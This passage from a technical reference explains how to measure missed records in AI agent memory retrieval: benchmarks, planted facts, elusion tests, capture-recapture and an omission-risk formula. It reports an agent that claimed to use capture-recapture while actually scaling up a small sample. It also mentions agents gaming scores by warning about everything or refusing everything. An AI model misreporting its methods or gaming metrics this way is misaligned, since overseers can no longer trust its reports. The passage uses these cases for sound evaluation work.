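The standard memory benchmarks follow the Cranfield design, with a conversation in place of the documents. LoCoMo lists, for each question, the identifiers of the dialogue turns that contain the answer. LongMemEval marks the sessions that hold the evidence and the relevant turns within them. Its builders wrote the questions and evidence first, then mixed the evidence sessions with unrelated ones. A tester can calculate recall on either benchmark by comparing the retrieved turns or sessions with the labels.

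These labels can make recall appear too low, the opposite of the error a pool can cause. Suppose a user names her dentist in three sessions and the benchmark labels only one. A retriever that returns either of the others has found the answer but is scored as a miss. The smaller version of LongMemEval has 500 questions with histories of about 115,000 tokens each, so a model could read every history once to check for such cases for about $290.

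The benchmarks also test a narrow range of needs. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) puts LoCoMo's conversations at only about 9,000 tokens and criticises LongMemEval's synthetic conversations for covering too few topics. It also notes that most LongMemEval tasks can be recast as retrieving the right segments of a conversation. These tasks therefore rarely test indirect requests like the boiler booking.

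### Planting a known fact

A tester who adds the facts to the store knows the exact denominator for recall, so no pool is needed. If a team plants 60 facts, asks one question that depends on each, and sees 42 of the facts reach the context, recall for the planted facts is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. The early Cranfield test worked in much the same way, except that it started from documents already in the collection.

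Planting can also test how a system handles updates. Hu and colleagues placed a fact and a later version that contradicts it in contexts of up to 262,000 tokens, then asked questions that only the newer version answers correctly. The tester then knows which records are relevant and which one determines the correct answer.

Writing a fact directly into the memory store tests only retrieval, while mentioning it in conversation also tests whether the system saves it. Ma and colleagues planted 1,550 hidden facts through conversation, 31 for each simulated user. To avoid giving the facts away, they had each task ask for help on a neighbouring topic, and a separate model that saw only the task text rejected any task that revealed the answer. When a fact later proved hard to recover, another model checked the transcript to see whether the simulated user had ever disclosed it, since an undisclosed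 fact could otherwise be counted as a memory failure.

The miss rate on planted facts is a poor guide to how often omissions happen naturally, because it depends on how many hard cases the team chooses to include. In InMind, which also used planted facts, the same search found nearly all of them when the request asked for them directly, but few when the request was indirect.

The wording is also artificial, because a tester who writes a fact and its question together tends to use the same words in both. Swanson argued in the 1960s that the way the Cranfield testers obtained their relevance judgments had influenced the results. Real notes are often vague or incomplete, or rely on things the writer knew at the time. Testers can also plant only the dangers they have thought of, so a danger such as a guarantee is left out if nobody on the team imagined it.

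### Scores that don't need the total

Another approach is to drop the total number of relevant records from the formula. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, propose a measure called T:

T = (1 − α)p − αn/K

K is the number of records retrieved, p is how many of them are relevant, n is how many are not, and α sets how heavily irrelevant records count. They compared it with the F measure, which combines precision and recall and needs the total number of relevant records, N:

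F = p / (αK + (1 − α)N)

Schwartz and colleagues tested how well each measure tracked the quality of answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the retrieved documents. The same model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written from all the relevant documents. T did about as well as F overall, better on scientific abstracts and worse on web search questions. T mostly beat nDCG, the rank-weighted score described earlier. But the researchers chose the α that gave T and F their highest correlations in each subset of the data. This gave both measures an advantage over nDCG, which has no α.

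T is useful for monitoring a live system, but it can't detect an omission. Suppose a search returns five records, three of them relevant, and α is 0.5. T is 1.3 whether the store holds three relevant records or 30, whereas F falls from 0.75 to 0.17. Schwartz and colleagues also tested a version of F that replaces N with the number of relevant records in the top 2K results. With K at five, this version would count the heating note at rank seven but not a record at rank 14. Their questions had two to 15 relevant documents each, so the results may not hold for questions with many more.

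Documentation for a vector database may also give a recall figure, which usually means the share of the mathematically nearest records that a fast approximate search finds. *ANN Search* (2026) found that lowering this kind of recall from high to moderate or low levels made a negligible difference to answer quality. The nearest records may not include the relevant ones, so this result doesn't show that missing relevant records is harmless.

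### A protocol for testing a memory store

The following protocol is a synthesis of these methods, with suggested numbers, for a team that wants to test its own agent.

1. **Freeze a copy of the store.** Record the embedding model, the cutoff, any filters and the version of the agent, and run every test on the copy.

2. **Draw 200 real requests at random from the logs.** Include requests that don't seem to need memory, since booking a boiler service would look like one of them. Get users' permission before anyone reads their notes.

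3. **Judge the whole store if it is small enough.** Have a language model read every record for every request, in small batches. For 500 short notes and 200 requests, this costs about $50 at $5 per million tokens. For a larger store, pool the top 50 results from several different methods: word matching, two unrelated embedding models, a person searching by hand, and an agent that first lists facts that could make the action wrong and then searches for each.

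4. **Have people check the labels.** Ask the model to mark records as relevant or decisive and to list any sufficient sets. The user, or someone who knows the user's affairs, should review every record marked decisive and a random sample of those marked irrelevant. A second person should judge some of the same records so that the team can report how often they agree.

5. **Test the pool, if there is one.** Remove the relevant records that only one method found, recalculate recall, and repeat for each method. A large change suggests that more records remain unfound, but a small one doesn't prove the pool complete.

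6. **Plant 60 facts in a second copy.** People who haven't seen the retriever's results should write them in the style of real notes. Each fact needs a direct question and an indirect request that depends on it, and some should replace an older fact. Check that no existing note already gives the same information.

7. **Run the agent and save its context and output.** For each request, record whether every decisive record or a complete sufficient set reached the context. If not, record whether the output gave any sign that evidence might be missing.

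8. **Report real and planted results separately, as counts.** Repeat the test after any change to the retriever or the way the system writes memories, and as the store grows.

Suppose the judges find that 40 of the 200 real requests depended on a decisive record. The record reached the context in 28 cases, and in three of the other 12 the agent warned that it might be missing something. That leaves nine silent omissions, or 4.5% of all requests and 22.5% of those that depended on memory. The true number could be higher if the judges overlooked other decisive records. If the agent also retrieved 57 of the 60 planted facts for direct questions but only 18 for indirect requests, the team should look first at how the agent forms its queries and which facts it always keeps visible. A combined rate for the planted and real results would be misleading because it would depend on how many facts the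 team chose to plant.

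## Estimating what a single search missed

A live search, unlike a test collection, has no list of correct results to check against. Lawyers face this problem when they must hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit, as do medical researchers when they try to collect every study of a treatment. Both fields estimate what a finished search missed without judging the whole collection. Their methods also work on an agent's memory store, but they require either far more relevance judgments than people tend to expect or an assumption about searches that is often false.

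### Sampling the records left behind

Elusion is the share of unretrieved records that are relevant. In an elusion test, a reviewer draws a random sample of the unretrieved records and judges whether each one is relevant.

Suppose a store holds 10,000 records and a search retrieves 40, of which 30 are relevant. A reviewer draws 500 of the other 9,960 at random and finds 2 relevant ones. Estimated elusion is 2/500, or 0.4%, which implies about 40 missed records among the 9,960. Estimated recall is then 30/(30 + 40), or 43%.

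The same search had an elusion of 0.4%, which sounds excellent, but a recall of 43%. Elusion is low whenever relevant records are rare, so it would have been only about 0.7% even if the search had returned nothing.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on two records. The exact 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.05% to 1.44%, or roughly 5 to 143 missed records, so recall could be anywhere from 17% to 86%.

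Even if the sample contains no relevant records, the search may have missed some. If true elusion is e, the chance that 500 random draws contain nothing relevant is about (1 − e)^500, which stays above 5% until e reaches 0.6%. At 95% confidence, such a sample is therefore still consistent with up to about 60 missed records and recall as low as 33%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on elusion as 3 divided by the sample size.

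### How many judgments a guarantee takes

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that judging only the records a search returned, though much less work, cannot show how many relevant records it missed. Like the model, an auditor who sees only those records cannot tell what is missing, because they would look the same even if every unretrieved record were relevant. Any limit on the number of misses based on them alone must therefore allow for the entire unretrieved pool.

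They also prove how many unretrieved records an auditor has to judge. To show that a search missed fewer than m of N₀ unretrieved records, the number of judgments must grow in proportion to N₀/m, even if the auditor picks each record after seeing the previous labels. A random sample with no relevant records in it is enough if its size is at least

N₀(1 − δ^(1/m))

where δ is the accepted chance of error. The table applies this to the 9,960 unretrieved records, with δ at 5%.

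| To show that the search missed fewer than | Judgments needed | Recall this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 294 | 23% |
| 10 records | 2,579 | 77% |
| 4 records | 5,251 | 91% |
| 1 record | 9,462 | 100% |

The last row applies to a single decisive record, such as the heating note. To be 95% sure that the search did not miss it, someone has to judge 95% of the records the search did not return, so judging all of them would take little more work.

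This is the worst-case result, for an auditor who assumes nothing about where the misses are. In practice, many of them may rank just below the cutoff, and a reviewer can find those by reading further down the list, much as Blair and Maron sampled close to the lawyers' queries. But the rest of the store needs its own sample. Suppose the reviewer judges ranks 41 to 500 and finds 36 relevant records, then samples 500 of the remaining 9,500 and finds none. Those 9,500 could still contain 57 relevant records.

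The guarantees also require the team to finalize the search before anyone sees the labels. If the team studies the missed records and improves the retriever, it needs a fresh sample to certify the new version. The labels must also be correct, which is hard when relevant records are rare. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant records would mark about 5 of the 500 as relevant, which implies about 100 missed records even if the search missed none. A judge that overlooks 30% of relevant records raises the upper limit on missed records after a clean sample from about 60 to about 85.

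Estimating recall to a useful precision takes even more work. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) estimate that a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires roughly 385 relevant documents. This comes from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05². If 1% of documents are relevant, a reviewer needs about 38,500 random draws to find that many. The store in the example has only 10,000 records, and only about 70 of them are relevant, so it doesn't contain enough relevant records to meet the requirement.

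Legal practitioners have not always respected these limits. Yang and colleagues describe "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For 9,960 records, that margin is about 200 records, several times the number the search found, although the actual margin is narrower when elusion is close to zero. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can measure recall.

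### Deciding when to stop reading

In technology-assisted review, people judge documents in batches, and a model learns from their judgments which documents to show them next. Someone has to decide when to stop the review, just as an agent that keeps searching has to decide when to stop.

Many stopping rules use only the judgments reviewers have already made. One stops the review when recent batches contain few relevant documents. Another, the knee method, stops it when the rate of new finds falls far enough below the earlier rate. These rules, which Yang and colleagues class as heuristic, give no statistical guarantee. A run of poor batches may mean that few relevant documents remain, or only that the model has found most of those that use one wording. In the STAIRS case, a review could have run out of documents that mention an "accident" while many about an "unfortunate situation" remained.

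Random samples give firmer grounds for stopping, but reviewers can misuse them. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) criticize the common practice of sampling the unread documents, stopping if none is relevant, and otherwise reading more and testing again. Each repeat gives the team another chance to pass by luck. Suppose many relevant documents remain, but a sample has a 20% chance of containing none. If the extra reading barely changes that chance, the probability of at least one false pass in five tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

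The proposed Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule sets the stopping condition before the review starts. Someone draws documents at random until the sample contains a set number of relevant ones, and hides the sample from the reviewers. The review ends when it has independently found enough of those relevant documents. To establish 80% recall with 95% confidence using a sample with 14 relevant documents, the review must find all 14. If it has found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it has found all 14 is below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13, the chance could be as high as 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit.

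Finding all 14 can be slow, because the review has to continue until it reaches the hardest one. With 30 relevant documents in the sample, the review has to find only 28 of them, and with 158, only 135. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles on nine topics, drawing 100 different samples of each size. On one topic, the maximum work for a review was 14 times as great with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. Drawing a larger sample therefore often reduced the total work.

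The exception was a rare topic, Algeria, where the sample contained about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. Agent memory may often be closer to this case. In the 10,000-record store, before starting the review, a reviewer would need to draw about 2,000 records at random to find 14 relevant ones.

A recall target also suits litigation better than it suits an agent. US court rules require a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, as Roitblat (2022) explains in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*. *FOMO* (2021) argues that missed documents rarely add a topic that the found ones lack. In its example, a search finds 100,000 relevant documents and, by its formula, misses 25,000. The paper calculates that the missed documents would add a new topic in at most about 2.6% of cases.

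That figure applies to a topic common enough to have a 95% chance of appearing among the found documents. A fact recorded in only one document, as the boiler guarantee was, has a 20% chance of being missed, even if the misses are random. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) objects to recall targets for a related reason and proposes stopping according to the value of the decision the search informs.

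### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many records a search missed without a sample of unretrieved records. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to literature searches by two people working separately.

Suppose one search finds n₁ = 30 relevant records, another finds n₂ = 25, and m = 15 appear in both. The second search found 15 of the first search's 30, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant records in the store, its 25 must be half of the total, N:

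m/n₁ = n₂/N

N = n₁n₂/m = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The two searches found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different relevant records out of an estimated 50, so they missed about 10. This estimate requires reading only the records that at least one search returned.

Capture-recapture doesn't contradict Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof, because it replaces the missing labels with the assumptions that the searches are independent and that every relevant record is equally easy to find.

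Even when the assumption holds, small numbers make the estimate unstable. Chapman's widely used correction lowers the estimate from 10 missing records to 9.4. Webster and Kemp show that the corrected estimate tends to be too low, and their exact calculation for the standard version of the problem gives 13.5 with a standard deviation of 7.8. An agent's top-five lists are even smaller. The uncorrected formula gives a total of three and no misses when two searches return the same three relevant notes, whatever else is in the store, and an infinite total when they share none.

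With more than two searches, Chao's estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of different records found, where f₁ is the number of records found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. Many records found only once suggest that many others were missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when to stop a review, and reports that they worked well in simulations.

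*Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was instructed to use capture-recapture to estimate how many useful documents several sources held. The agent named the method but scaled up a small sample instead, and put one source at 100 documents. Chao's formula later gave 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498. An overseer who reads "estimated by capture-recapture" in an agent's report should therefore check the log for the calculation.

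### When both searches miss the same records

Suppose the store in the two-search example really holds 100 relevant records. Fifty use wording close to the request, and neither search can find the other fifty. Among the first fifty, the searches are independent and produce the same counts of 30, 25 and 15, so the formula again gives 50, half the true number.

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records in the store | 50 | 100 |
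| Recall of the first search | 60% | 30% |
| Recall of both searches together | 80% | 40% |

The counts contain no evidence of the other fifty records. A milder form of the same error occurs when some records are merely harder to find than others. Both searches tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

Agents are especially prone to this error. When an agent rewords a query, the same language model writes both versions, and both usually go through the same embedding model to the same index. Two queries about lilies will probably both miss the note about the cat, and the search will look nearly complete because their results agree. A different embedding model helps only if it fails on different records. In the InMind tests, both embedding models missed most of the needed facts, so two such searches would usually have missed the same fact.

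*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how badly shared failures can distort an estimate, though for activity logs rather than retrieval. The study replayed recorded agent sessions while the components that forwarded two logs shut down together and restarted, then estimated how many actions had taken place. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet the intervals were typically only about four actions wide. Adding an independent record, the final state of the environment, brought the true number inside the interval in 269 runs (97%, or 90% if the 23 runs excluded for technical problems count as failures).

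Other departures from the assumption make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) describes an earlier study that counted citations in mathematics textbooks by label and by name. Because an author needs only one of the two, the methods found few of the same citations, which inflated the estimated total. A keyword search and an embedding search could likewise complement each other on some records and both miss others. An auditor can't tell from the overlap which effect is larger.

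False matches also inflate the estimated total. Takamatsu and colleagues compared a text search with a complete index of the dependencies in a computer-checked proof. The text search had a precision of 81.8%, and capture-recapture gave 1.22 times the true number. This ratio equals 1/0.818 because false matches add to one list but not to the overlap. An auditor should therefore remove irrelevant records from both lists before applying the formula.

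A random sample of the whole store can serve as a second search that is independent of the first by design. The share of relevant records in the sample that the first search also found is then an ordinary estimate of recall. But this approach brings back the sample-size problem that capture-recapture was supposed to avoid.

### Conformal guarantees for retrieval

Conformal prediction uses past examples to choose a cutoff that keeps a set share of relevant records. Suppose a team has 99 past requests, each with one relevant record, and wants to keep 90% of such records. It sorts the 99 relevance scores from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as its cutoff. If the next request resembles the earlier ones, its relevant record is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when its score is added to the list. It scores above the cutoff if it ranks in the top 90, so it has a 90% chance of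 being kept.

The cutoff replaces a fixed k, so a search may return three records for one request and thirty for another. The team needs to label the examples only once, and each new search then only requires comparing scores. The condition that new cases resemble the old ones is called exchangeability.

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to snippets of documents that a search had already retrieved. The method kept the intended share of relevant snippets, with targets from 60% to 95%. By comparison, keeping the top 30 snippets preserved 76% of the relevant ones, and keeping the top 25 preserved 68%. A language model labeled the snippets for relevance, and people checked a tenth of the labels.

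The guarantee covers only what happens after retrieval. If the search returns five notes and the heating note ranks seventh, the filter never receives it. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that high-scoring passages come from the right source, but it too applies only to passages the search returned.

A team could instead apply the cutoff to the scores of all the records in the store, so that the guarantee covered the retriever as well. But if many relevant records score no higher than unrelated ones, as the cat note does for a request about lilies, the cutoff has to be so low that much of the store enters the context.

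*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The method returns one set of passages that supports a claim and one that contradicts it. With a weaker scoring model, the average supporting set grew from 3.26 passages to 6.71, while coverage fell only from 92% to 88%, against a target of 90%.

The method's standard version guarantees that the set contains at least one valid passage. A stricter version, for questions that need several records together, aims to include every valid passage. It did so for 91.6% of claims, compared with 45.7% for the standard version, but the average set grew to 8.31 passages.

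Coverage fell when new cases differed from the calibration examples. A cutoff set on one collection of claims reached 77.9% coverage on another, instead of 90%. A live system would have the same problem if users started asking about new subjects or the store changed.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over requests. Suppose nine requests in ten are direct, and the system covers 98% of those but only 20% of the indirect ones. Overall coverage is then about 90%, which meets the target. Separate cutoffs for different kinds of request would expose this, but the team would first have to recognize which requests are indirect.

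Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small test with live retrieval. A keyword search returned eight passages for each of 60 questions, a language model wrote answers, and the system checked the 194 claims in them. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of the claims, and no evidence either way for 142 of those. The system never abstained, so it labelled each of those 142 claims as supported or contradicted.

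The test is unusual because 170 of the claims were remarks about missing context, which the model had apparently detected was missing. But it shows that the coverage guarantee offers no protection once the search has missed the evidence.

### Auditing a store that is searched all day

The table compares the methods for an agent whose store holds 10,000 notes of 100 tokens each and handles 5,000 searches a day. A language model makes the judgments at $5 per million tokens. The costs leave out instructions, output and human checks.

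| Method | What it provides | What it assumes | Cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole store | A list of the misses | The judge is accurate | $5.00 |
| Elusion test on 500 records | A wide range for the number missed | A random sample, a fixed search and accurate labels | $0.25 |
| Certified stopping rule with 14 sampled relevant records | Recall of at least 80%, with 95% confidence | The same, and reading continues until all 14 turn up | About $1.00, plus the reading |
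| Capture-recapture with two lists of 40 | An estimate of the number missed | Independent searches and equally findable records | $0.04 |
| Conformal cutoff | A set share of relevant records kept, on average | New requests resemble the calibration examples | Almost nothing after calibration, plus a longer context |

An elusion test on every search would cost $1,250 a day, and each result would be too imprecise to act on. It makes more sense to repeat the whole-store judging from the earlier test protocol on a random batch of requests. A model could do this for 300 requests at $1,500 a week. If it finds that the search missed a decisive record for 12 of them, the estimated miss rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%. If it finds none, the miss rate is probably below 1%.

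Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest sampling pairs of one request and one unretrieved record instead. The same $1,500 would cover 3 million pairs, spread over many more requests. But a scattered sample would rarely contain all the records that one request needs, so it couldn't show whether a sufficient set was incomplete. Reading the whole store for fewer requests can show this, but for a store of a million notes it would cost $500 per request, and the auditor would have to use pooling or sampling.

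The audit should cover everything that reached the context, including the results of follow-up searches. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* points out that recall is a property of the whole effort, not of one tool. A judge that wrongly flags one irrelevant record in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false alarms in those 3 million judgments, so a stronger model could screen the flagged records before people check the rest.

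Each weekly audit needs a new random sample of requests. If a team keeps adjusting its retriever and retesting it on the same requests until the result looks good, it repeats the mistake that Lewis and colleagues found in document review. A conformal cutoff also needs fresh examples, which the weekly audits can supply.

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), an audit of the companies and websites that language models name over repeated calls, reports the items it observed separately from its estimate of those still unseen. An audit of memory could likewise report the misses it counted separately from those it inferred.

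A batch audit estimates how often the system misses notes, but it can't show whether the search for today's booking missed a decisive one. For routine searches, a team could run a second, different search and look further if the results disagree, though agreement wouldn't prove that the search was complete. For a rare and costly action, such as a $42,800 payment, the agent can have a model read everything, since the five-dollar cost is small compared with the payment.

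## From missed records to omission risk

An agent whose search misses a decisive record for 4% of requests might make a few poor restaurant suggestions or a mistaken $42,800 payment. Omission risk is the expected loss from decisions an agent makes when its search has missed a decisive record and the agent doesn't disclose the gap. To estimate it, a team needs to know how often the search misses such records, how often the agent then proceeds without a warning, and how much loss the resulting mistakes cause.

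### Why average recall hides the danger

Recall counts every relevant record equally. Suppose the woman asks for a summary of her trip to Lisbon, and the search finds 10 of her 60 notes about it. Recall is only 17%, but the summary may be fine if the other 50 notes repeat the same information. Before the boiler booking, a search might find nine of ten relevant notes and miss only the heating note, in which case recall is 90% but she still loses her guarantee.

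Averaging over different kinds of failure causes a similar problem. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) tested five small models on 120 scripted episodes. One model averaged 77.5% with partial credit, but passed only 1 of the 24 episodes that tested whether it kept one user's information from another. They point out that showing a user someone else's data is a serious failure, while a stale address is a nuisance. Their risk categories don't include records that a search misses.

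Recall predicts success in some settings. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), when the model received the stored fact a question needed, it answered correctly about 71% to 75% of the time under every condition tested, so accuracy was roughly proportional to recall. But each question needed only one fact, and every wrong answer counted the same.

### Finding the whole set

Suppose a decision needs three records, and the search independently finds each one with probability 0.8. Average recall is 80%, but the chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or 51%. If the decision needs six records, the chance of finding them all is 26%. Most questions in WorldMemArena, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, need one or two pieces of evidence, and the more complex ones need five or six.

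In real searches, misses are rarely independent. If the search always finds all three records or none, the agent has the full set 80% of the time. If it never misses more than one record per search, 60% of searches miss a record, so the agent has the full set only 40% of the time. Average recall is 80% in both cases, so a team has to count complete sets directly to know how often the agent has all three records.

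In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, Li and colleagues define complete evidence recall as the share of questions for which a method retrieves every annotated record. Their full method did so for 62.0% of 200 LoCoMo questions, but for only 12.1% of the 33 that required linking several facts. A language model judged the retrieved evidence sufficient for 30.3% of those 33, so an agent can probably answer some questions without every annotated record.

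Counting partial success can also rank the wrong system higher. On LongMemEval-S, A-Mem found at least one annotated piece of evidence for 82.2% of questions, compared with 64.8% for Mem0. But A-Mem's retrieved set was sufficient for only 38% of questions, compared with 48% for Mem0.

A retriever with a better average can also fail on questions that an older one handled. *QueryFlow* (2026) compares a new retriever with an older one on 4,596 questions. The new one found the complete set for 348 questions where the older one had missed something, but missed part of the set for 86 questions where the older one had found it all. The new retriever is clearly better overall, but it is not an improvement for a team if the requests where an omission would do the most harm resemble those 86.

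### Building omission risk from its parts

Several researchers already measure the value of memory by the losses it prevents. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "omission risk" when deciding which details a system should store. It multiplies the chance that the system would wrongly reconstruct a missing detail by the effect of that error on the answer.

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, simulated refund decisions by an agent that could store only one of two notes, one about online eligibility and the other about in-store eligibility. They swapped which kind of refund had the larger losses from errors. A method that ranked notes by the consequences of the agent's actions changed its choice in 243 of 400 cases, while a method that learned from prediction errors never did. This second method made fewer wrong refunds (24 against 40)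 and caused less rework, but its total loss was higher (1,337 against 1,249). The difference in loss could be due to chance, but the example shows how a system can make fewer mistakes and still have a greater total loss.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also measures memory's value by the losses it avoids. In the paper, a system that fails to deliver an answer with probability p has risk (1 − p)r + pρ, where r is the expected loss when it delivers an answer and ρ is the loss when it fails.

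None of these formulas has a separate term for whether the agent discloses a gap. The following definition is this reference's own synthesis, which adds one:

omission risk = P(M) × P(U | M) × E[L | M, U]

M means that the store holds a decisive record, or a sufficient set of records, that doesn't reach the agent's context. U means that the agent answers or acts without disclosing that evidence may be missing. L is the extra loss compared with a run in which the agent had the evidence and used it properly.

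The next table applies the formula to two kinds of request, with invented numbers. The missing note might record that a guest dislikes sushi when the request is for a restaurant suggestion, or that the supplier has already been paid when the request is for a payment.

| | Restaurant suggestion | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the search misses stored decisive evidence | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that the agent then proceeds without disclosure | 90% | 25% |
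| Average loss when it does | $4 | $20,000 |
| Omission risk per request | $1.08 | $50 |

The restaurant search misses decisive evidence 30 times as often, but the payment has about 46 times the risk.

The restaurant figure leaves out rare, serious cases. Suppose that in one request in 1,000 the search misses a note about a guest's severe allergy, the agent proceeds without disclosure in 90% of those cases, and the average loss is then $50,000. That adds $45 to the expected loss per request and makes restaurant suggestions nearly as risky as payments. A test of 200 random requests has about an 82% chance of including no such case, so a team should test severe cases separately and then weight them by how often they occur.

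Because the parts multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. If a one-day hold on payments lets the company cancel half of the wrong ones at no cost, the hold reduces the risk as much as halving the search's miss rate.

### What existing measurements can supply

A team can estimate the miss rate by having a model read the whole store for each request in a random sample of real requests, as in the audit described earlier. Benchmarks such as InMind, by Li and colleagues, are less suitable because their miss rates depend on which cases the researchers chose to include.

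Studies have only partly measured the chance that an agent proceeds without disclosing a gap. In EpiSEM-Bench, Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents took a prohibited action when their tools withheld a fact, but not whether the agents mentioned a gap. The MExAS audit checked for disclosure, but only in searches for complete lists.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) has a similar measure for agents that make computer-aided designs. Its silent-failure rate counts runs in which the agent produces a valid solid object and reports that it is done, but the object fails at least one check against the specification. A team testing memory could count silent omissions the same way after labelling the decisive records.

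Disclosure is hard to judge reliably. In *Remembered as Brief*, which studies what models leave out of their answers, two model judges agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer signalled that something was missing. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. A team therefore needs a written rule for what counts as disclosure, and people should check a sample of the labels.

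The same study shows why a team should measure misses and disclosure separately. In one test, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite not to omit important information and to mention any details it left out reduced silent omissions from 54% of answers to 5%. But the share of answers that missed a critical item fell only from 68% to 58%. Disclosure may be harder after a retrieval miss, because the agent can't name a record it never received.

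The loss has not been measured in a comparable way. Chen and Cheng chose the costs in their simulation, and Zeng and colleagues measured changes in the probability of the correct answer, not harm to a user. *Remembered as Brief* had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each answer. In every condition, between 20% and 23% of plans were harmful or uninformed, even when a preference planted by a web page had made some models omit critical items from most answers. A capable reader can use general knowledge to fill in some omissions, such as the danger of running a generator in a garage, but not the woman's boiler guarantee.

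Severity grades are a practical substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two models grading the importance of clinical details without a written guide barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18). Another pair of models, grading different details with a guide, reached 0.66. Two clinicians who used the guide on separate findings matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

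A team could attach a rough cost range to each grade. If the average loss from a wrong payment is between $2,000 and $50,000, the payment's omission risk in the example is between $5 and $125. Even the lower end is above the $1.08 for ordinary restaurant suggestions.

### Undisclosed gaps and false warnings

An agent can reduce its omission risk on paper by warning about everything. To detect this, a team should report two rates together. These definitions are also this reference's own synthesis:

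- **Undisclosed gap rate:** among runs with a decisive omission, the share in which the agent gives no sign that evidence may be missing.
- **False warning rate:** among runs with sufficient evidence, the share in which the agent warns that evidence may be missing.

In the earlier test of 200 requests, the search missed a decisive record in 12, and the agent warned in 3 of those. Suppose the other 188 runs had sufficient evidence and the agent warned in 10 of them. The table compares this agent with three agents that ignore the evidence when deciding whether to warn.

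| Agent | Undisclosed gap rate | False warning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | 9/12 = 75% | 10/188 = 5% |
| Always warns | 0% | 100% |
| Never warns | 100% | 0% |
| Warns at random in 30% of runs | About 70% | About 30% |

The agent that always warns has a perfect undisclosed gap rate, but its warnings don't help anyone decide which answers to check, even if it tailors each one to the request. Similarly, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on EpiSEM-Bench's safety margin. A company might still check every payment, since a $10 check costs less than the $50 risk in the example, but it could do that without any warnings.

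If an agent warns at random, the two rates add up to about 100%, however often it warns. The tested agent's rates add up to 80%, which suggests its warnings carry some information. But with only 12 omissions, the 95% interval for its undisclosed gap rate runs from about 43% to 95%.

Runs where the decisive fact was never in the store belong in neither rate, and a team should count them separately. The search didn't miss the fact, but a warning that evidence may be missing would be correct.

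When two agents differ on both rates, the better choice depends on how much harm a missed omission does compared with a false alarm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares two ways of finding omissions in clinical notes. One detected 36.9% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. The other detected 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. If 100 of 1,000 notes had omissions, the first would catch about 37 and raise about 56 false alarms, while the second would catch about 25 and raise about 24. In that case, the first is better if missing an omission does more harm than about 2.6 false alarms.

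Another option is to hold one rate fixed. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) compares the risk from unsuitable memories only after each system has retrieved at least 80% of the required evidence, so a system can't look safer just by returning less. A team could similarly adjust each agent until its false warning rate was 5%, then compare how often each agent leaves a gap undisclosed.

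### When retrieving more makes things worse

The simplest way to miss fewer records is to raise the cutoff, but this may also add more outdated or distracting records to the context. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven memory systems at different cutoffs and found the fewest retrieval problems at eight to ten records. Lower cutoffs often left out the key fact, while higher ones often buried it among irrelevant records.

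Other results suggest that the effect depends on the task and the model. In *According to Me* (2026), scores barely changed between two and 20 records. In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, adding nine irrelevant facts to the one required fact lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. But *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), which used GPT-4o, found that answers eventually reflected the user's constraints less as the context grew, even on a benchmark where accuracy stayed fairly stable. Losing constraints matters because decisive records often forbid something.

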